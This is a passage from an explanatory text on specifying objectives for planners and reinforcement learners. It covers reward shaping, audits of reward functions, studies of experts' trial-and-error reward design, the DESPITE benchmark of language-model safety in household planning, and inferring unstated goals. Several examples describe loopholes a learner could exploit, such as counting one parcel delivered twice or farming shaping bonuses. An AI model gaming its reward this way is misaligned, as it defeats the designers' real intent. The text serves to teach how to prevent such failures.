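$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

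because the potentials in between cancel out, as the intermediate utilities did in over-subscription planning. If the run never ends, the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, then $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks towards zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. All policies start from the same state, so the shaping changes their scores by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone. A policy that was nearly the best without shaping is still nearly the best with it.

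Leaving out the factor $\gamma$ in front of $\Phi(s')$ can reward detours. If a designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ with a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus for a detour is 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03. The learner can collect this small bonus repeatedly, and in a task where moves carry no penalty, that could be enough to keep it from the goal.

The end of a run also needs care, because the last potential still counts towards the total reward. Suppose a courier robot's potential rises by 3 for every street it gets closer to the customer, and the run also ends if its battery dies. If the battery dies when the robot is three streets closer than where it started, the robot keeps 9 points for a failed delivery. Setting the potential to zero in every final state removes this reward.

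*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any reward change not derived from a potential may make a worse policy look best, unless the change only multiplies all rewards by a positive constant or the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged.

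A good potential is an estimate of the score the learner can still expect. Ng and his colleagues tried this on a grid where each step scored −1 and a move in the chosen direction succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. If the potential equalled the true best score from every state, the best shaped score would be zero everywhere, which would make learning easy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its first estimates. Shaping of this kind is therefore a hint for the learner and not part of the objective.

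It also means that potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong objective. If the original reward leaves out damage to gardens, so does the shaped one. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* reports that, about twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm's experiments, newer algorithms learned to balance the bicycle and reach the target with a single agent and no shaping.

### Auditing an objective before use

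A designer can check an objective for bad encoding before any robot acts on it. The designer takes a bad outcome, a neutral one and a good one, and finds the gamble between the bad and the good that the objective scores the same as the neutral outcome. The designer then asks a person whether trading the neutral outcome for that gamble is acceptable.

Suppose a completed round earns the courier 10 points, a round on which it injures a pedestrian loses 50, and staying at the depot scores 0. If the probability of an injury is $p$, setting out and staying put score the same when

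$$10(1-p) - 50p = 0,$$

which gives $p = 1/6$. With these numbers, a maximiser sends the robot out even if it expects to injure somebody on every seventh round. The penalty of 50 looks severe beside a reward of 10, but the indifference point shows that it is far too small. If the company would accept at most one injury in a million rounds, the penalty has to be about ten million.

The same audit applies to Poole's robot with the key and the staircase. Its utility is 200 if it does nothing, 1,090 if it gets into the laboratory by the short route and −810 if it falls on the way. If the short route were the only one, the robot should try it whenever the probability of a fall was below 890/1,900, or about 47 per cent. This is not a criticism of Poole, who chose his numbers to illustrate a language, but anyone who copied them into a real robot would be accepting a risk of falling as high as that.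 The earlier conversions of a fuel weight into minutes of delay, and of a price per minute into minutes per parcel, were the same kind of audit without the probabilities.

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) includes the indifference point among its eight checks for reward functions. The table lists each check with an example of how the courier's reward could fail it.

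| What to look for | Example |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it is safe | One point for every street closer to the house |
| A ranking that people agree is wrong | Ten parcels and a crash score higher than nine parcels and no crash |
| Too much risk at the indifference point | The robot should set out even if one round in seven injures somebody |
| A loophole that a learner can find | Handing over the same parcel twice counts as two deliveries |
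| A missing outcome | Damage to gardens has no effect on the score |
| One outcome in two terms | The score subtracts both travel time and lateness |
| Tuning the reward by watching the learner | The designer raises the delivery bonus until the robot stops idling |
| An incomplete description | Nobody states the discount factor or when a run ends |

Failing any of the first five checks identifies a fault. The last three are warnings.

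Knox and colleagues then examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when the survey began. For ten of the publications, they tried to describe the reward completely, usually with help from the papers' authors. They report that most, and often all, of these rewards failed the tests in the first three checks.

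The clearest case was shaping, which here meant rewarding how a car drove as well as the results. Rewards in 13 of the 19 publications did this, and those in two more arguably did. They encouraged cars to keep close to the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, stay in one lane or increase their distance from other traffic. These behaviours are often sensible, but a bonus for passing, with no equal penalty for falling behind, can reward a car for dropping back and passing again. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best result the learner can reach, so a designer may notice only the faster learning.

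Because these checks need no trained car, a failed check indicates a fault in the encoding, not in the learning algorithm. The checks don't establish that the cars drove badly. A weak learner may never find the behaviour that a bad reward favours, so its driving may look acceptable until a stronger learner replaces it. Deciding which terms are shaping also takes judgement when a paper never states its true objective, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. Driving is also hard to encode because a reward has to combine progress, collisions, law, fuel, comfort and pollution, for people whose interests differ between regions and even between trips in the same car.

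An audit covers only the outcomes that somebody thinks to compare. For example, calculating the indifference point between a delivery and an injury does not show how the objective values gardens. Knox's later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, names discounting as another source of misaligned objectives, in addition to shaping and trial-and-error design.

### Experts who tuned rewards by trial and error

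*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how trial and error affects the reward function it produces. It reports a survey in which 22 of 24 experts had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They picked some numbers, trained a learner, watched it and changed the numbers.

The study used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a walled grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner has 200 steps and can move, eat or drink in each. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and in each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true measure of success is the number of steps in which the learner is not hungry. The reward designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

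Choosing four numbers sounds easy, but a sensible-looking choice can fail. Suppose a designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being fed. These numbers put the three conditions in the right order. To simplify, let food and water be six steps apart and let thirst return ten steps after each drink. A trip from the water then consists of six steps to the food, four meals and six thirsty steps back:

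$$6 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 1 + 6 \times (-1) = 1.$$

Staying at the water for the same 16 steps scores 16 × 0.5 = 8. The best policy drinks all day and never eats.

An earlier study of the same world found that the reward that worked best was −0.05 when the learner was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. With 0.5 for each of the four meals, the same trip scores −0.06 + 2 − 0.3 = 1.64, while staying at the water scores −0.16. Drinking while hungry still raises the reward slightly, from −0.05 to −0.01, but a learner that only drinks cannot reach a positive total.

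Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train the best learner they could. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy for the expert's reward differed significantly from what the expert intended. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in each state, as in the water example. A learning algorithm instead adds up the rewards over the whole run, so a small reward at every step can outweigh a large one that takes many steps to earn.

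Sixty-eight per cent of the experts' rewards were also overfit to one algorithm or setting, meaning that they beat some alternative reward there but lost to it across a wider range. Booth and colleagues had already seen this effect in computer experiments with 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the rewards by how well the trained learners did on the true measure, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm and ranked them again. The new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones, and some rewards moved from among the best to among the worst.

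The two percentages measure different faults. Whether a reward encodes the task depends only on its best policy, so the 53 per cent measures encoding errors and would remain even if every learner were perfect. Overfitting is a fault of training, since a reward can have the right best policy and still help one algorithm find it much more than another. (Changing the discount factor can also change the best policy, so that part of the experiment mixes the two faults.) A study of thirty people in a toy world cannot show how often engineers make such errors at work, where they have more time but also many more than four numbers to choose.

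Overfitting also makes published comparisons of algorithms less reliable. If researchers tune the reward with one algorithm and then test another on it, the second may do worse because the reward was tuned to the first.

### Goals written by language models

An author can also ask a language model to translate an ordinary sentence into a PDDL problem, then give the result to a classical planner. The Planetarium benchmark tests such translations with 145,918 pairs of descriptions and PDDL problems. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Of the model's translations, 96.1 per cent had valid syntax and 94.4 per cent described problems that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent matched the meaning of the description.

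On these figures, roughly seven in ten translations would have gone through a planner without an error and produced a plan for the wrong problem. Suppose the courier company asks for all ten parcels to be delivered, but the translation lists only nine in the goal. The file is valid PDDL, a plan exists, and the planner can prove that its plan is the shortest. Only a comparison with the original request would reveal the missing parcel. A better planner doesn't help, because it solves the same wrong problem. The seven-in-ten figure includes errors anywhere in the translation, not just in the goal, and it comes from a model that is now several generations old.

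Translation can still be better than letting a language model plan by itself. Zhang and colleagues report that NL2Plan, a system that writes a complete PDDL description from a short text, solved 10 of 15 tasks, compared with 2 of 15 for a language model that reasoned directly to a plan. When translation goes wrong, the result may be a valid plan for a different problem, whereas a language model that plans directly may produce actions the robot cannot carry out.

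More recent evidence comes from how Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, DESPITE. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 write 33,728 planning tasks from household planning datasets, a collection of social norms, and injury records from American hospitals. Although the model could revise each task up to five times, 46 per cent failed an automatic check that a planner could find both a safe and an unsafe way to reach the goal. A language model also checked the remaining 18,219 tasks for sense, and human reviewers then rejected 32.6 per cent of them.

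Human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had run correctly and passed an automatic review. This share includes more than encoding errors, since reviewers also rejected tasks that made no practical sense for a robot. They rejected 55.1 per cent of the tasks that were based on social norms, and whether a human taboo should apply to a robot is largely a matter of opinion.

### A danger counter with a limit of zero

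DESPITE tests whether a language model that plans for a robot will avoid dangers that its goal does not mention. One task asks the robot to put down a knife when a child is nearby. The robot can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or by putting it in a drawer, which takes a few more actions but keeps the knife away from the child.

Zhang and colleagues encode the difference with a numeric fluent $d$ that starts at 0. Certain actions raise it when a condition holds, such as putting the knife on the table while a child is near the table. A plan of $n$ actions is safe if it reaches the goal and

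$$d_n \le d_{\max},$$

where $d_n$ is the final value of the fluent. In DESPITE $d_{\max}$ is 0, so a single danger makes the plan unsafe. The models receive the actions, the goal and facts such as "a child is near the table", but not the danger fluent or its conditions. A program then checks the plans, so the verdict does not depend on another language model's opinion.

This counter is a threshold goal, so no benefit elsewhere can outweigh a danger, as one could if the designer subtracted points for each danger instead. The limit of zero works because actions in DESPITE have deterministic outcomes. If every trip carried a tiny risk of an accident, a limit of zero on that risk would keep the robot at the depot, and the designer would again face the question of the indifference point.

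The formalism also allows actions that lower the counter, such as mopping up a spill. Only the counter's final value matters, so a robot could cause a danger and cancel it afterwards, and mopping up a spill could offset breaking something else. To rule this out, a designer needs a flag that stays on once it is set.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. They accessed the commercial models in November 2025. The table shows the five models that planned best and one large open model from the middle of the range.

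| Model | Tasks with a working plan | Working plans that were safe | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks, but its plans for 28.3 per cent were dangerous. (The paper's main text gives 28.7 per cent, which is the sum of these two figures.) Social dangers, such as invading privacy, were harder to avoid than physical ones. GPT-5 planned safely in 86.9 per cent of tasks with physical dangers and 63.5 per cent of those with social dangers, although it found a working plan for more than 99 per cent of each.

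Safety intention, in the last column, measures how well a model avoids danger separately from how well it plans. To compute it, the checking program makes each action's preconditions true before the action, so that even a plan that would have failed runs to the end, and then examines the danger fluent. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of tasks with a working plan ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent, but safety intention ranged only from 38 to 57 per cent. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

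Safety intention is less reliable as a measure of weak planners. The program skips any action that does not exist in the domain, and a plan that does nothing triggers no danger, so a model can score well with a nonsensical plan. Zhang and colleagues inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program on all of them. They propose that the share of safe, working plans is roughly the product of the first and last columns. That product is 56.5 per cent for DeepSeek's model, against an actual share of 56.3, and 27.3 per cent for Llama, against an actual 21.6.

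In another test, the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks. GPT-5-mini's share of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points. A loss of planning ability cannot explain the drop, because the model still found working plans almost every time.

Every task had a safe reference plan, so a lack of safe solutions does not explain the dangerous plans. A classical planner finds a safe plan when its problem includes the danger fluent and the limit. Without them, it would often choose the dangerous plan, because the safe plan in a typical task takes one more action, as closing the fridge did for the household robot. The missing fluent is a fault in the encoding, and DESPITE measures how well a language model compensates by guessing what else matters. Even models that are excellent planners cannot be relied on to do this, though the results do not show how the same models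 would behave if they were told the dangers.

### Asking what the person expected

In *Goal Alignment*, Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan have the planner look for what a stated goal leaves out. They treat the goal as evidence of what the person expected to happen. People word a goal according to what they think the robot can do and how they expect it to do the task. If they are wrong, the goal may allow outcomes they never considered.

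In their example, somebody asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wanted the good leaves on the top shelf and did not say so. Asking "is that all you want?" would not help much, because people leave out conditions they cannot imagine being otherwise, such as that the tea should contain water.

Suppose, however, that the user also describes how to make the tea: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and brew them. The robot cannot climb ladders. But it can work out the final state that the user expects, by simulating this plan in the user's picture of the world. If $G^H$ is the stated goal, $G^*$ the true goal and $S$ the set of fluents true in the expected final state, then

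$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S.$$

The true goal contains at least what the user stated and at most what the user expected. If the robot can make everything in $S$ true, it can do so without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual fluents, such as whether it matters that the robot used the ladder.

To choose its questions, the robot looks for detours in the user's plan. Say the plan takes eight steps, while the quickest way to any tea would take four in the user's picture. Good leaves would explain the extra steps if the quickest plan for good tea also takes eight. Mechergui and Sreedharan give each fluent $f$ a weight proportional to

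$$e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi_f)|},$$

where $C(\pi^H)$ is the cost of the user's plan, $C(\hat\pi_f)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that achieves the stated goal and $f$, and $\beta$ expresses how carefully people are assumed to plan. With $\beta = 1$, good leaves get a weight of 1, and a fluent that the four-step plan already achieves gets $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02.

Wanting to use the ladder would explain the detour as well as wanting good leaves, so the robot has to ask the user to find out which was intended. If the user replies that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot looks for a plan that achieves everything else. It stops asking when it finds a plan that covers every fluent still in doubt, or when the user insists on something it cannot achieve. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible eight.

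Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 problems from planning competitions. They deleted one condition from each goal and made some of the simulated user's beliefs about the domain wrong. In 13 problems the robot did not need to ask any questions, because it could achieve everything the user expected. But it needed an average of 29.3 questions out of 55 in one problem with a Mars rover, and averages of between 2.6 and 7.3 out of at most eight in the five problems with stacks of blocks.

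These tests show that the method can recover a missing condition when its assumptions hold. The robot has to know what the user believes about the world, the user's plan has to achieve the true goal under those beliefs, and the user has to answer every question correctly. The tests involved no real users, who might lose patience well before the twenty-ninth question.

The method could in principle deal with the knife. If the user expects it to end up in the drawer, that fact is part of $S$, and the robot will either put it there or ask. The model also needs fluents to record dangers during the plan, such as interrupting a church service, and side effects. For example, if the user expects the floor to stay dry, the model must contain "the floor is dry", or the robot may achieve everything in $S$ and still flood the kitchen.

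Mechergui and Sreedharan treat only Boolean goals and leave numerical objectives to later work. Inverse reward design, a 2017 method, applies a similar idea to numerical rewards by treating the written reward as evidence about the true one. Booth and colleagues see support for this in their study, since the experts' rewards often gave information about the task without specifying it. Likewise, a request to the courier for "as many parcels as possible" may be evidence that the company had an ordinary working day in mind. The robot can ask whether that day included leaving the neighbour undisturbed only if its model has a fluent for whether the neighbour is disturbed.
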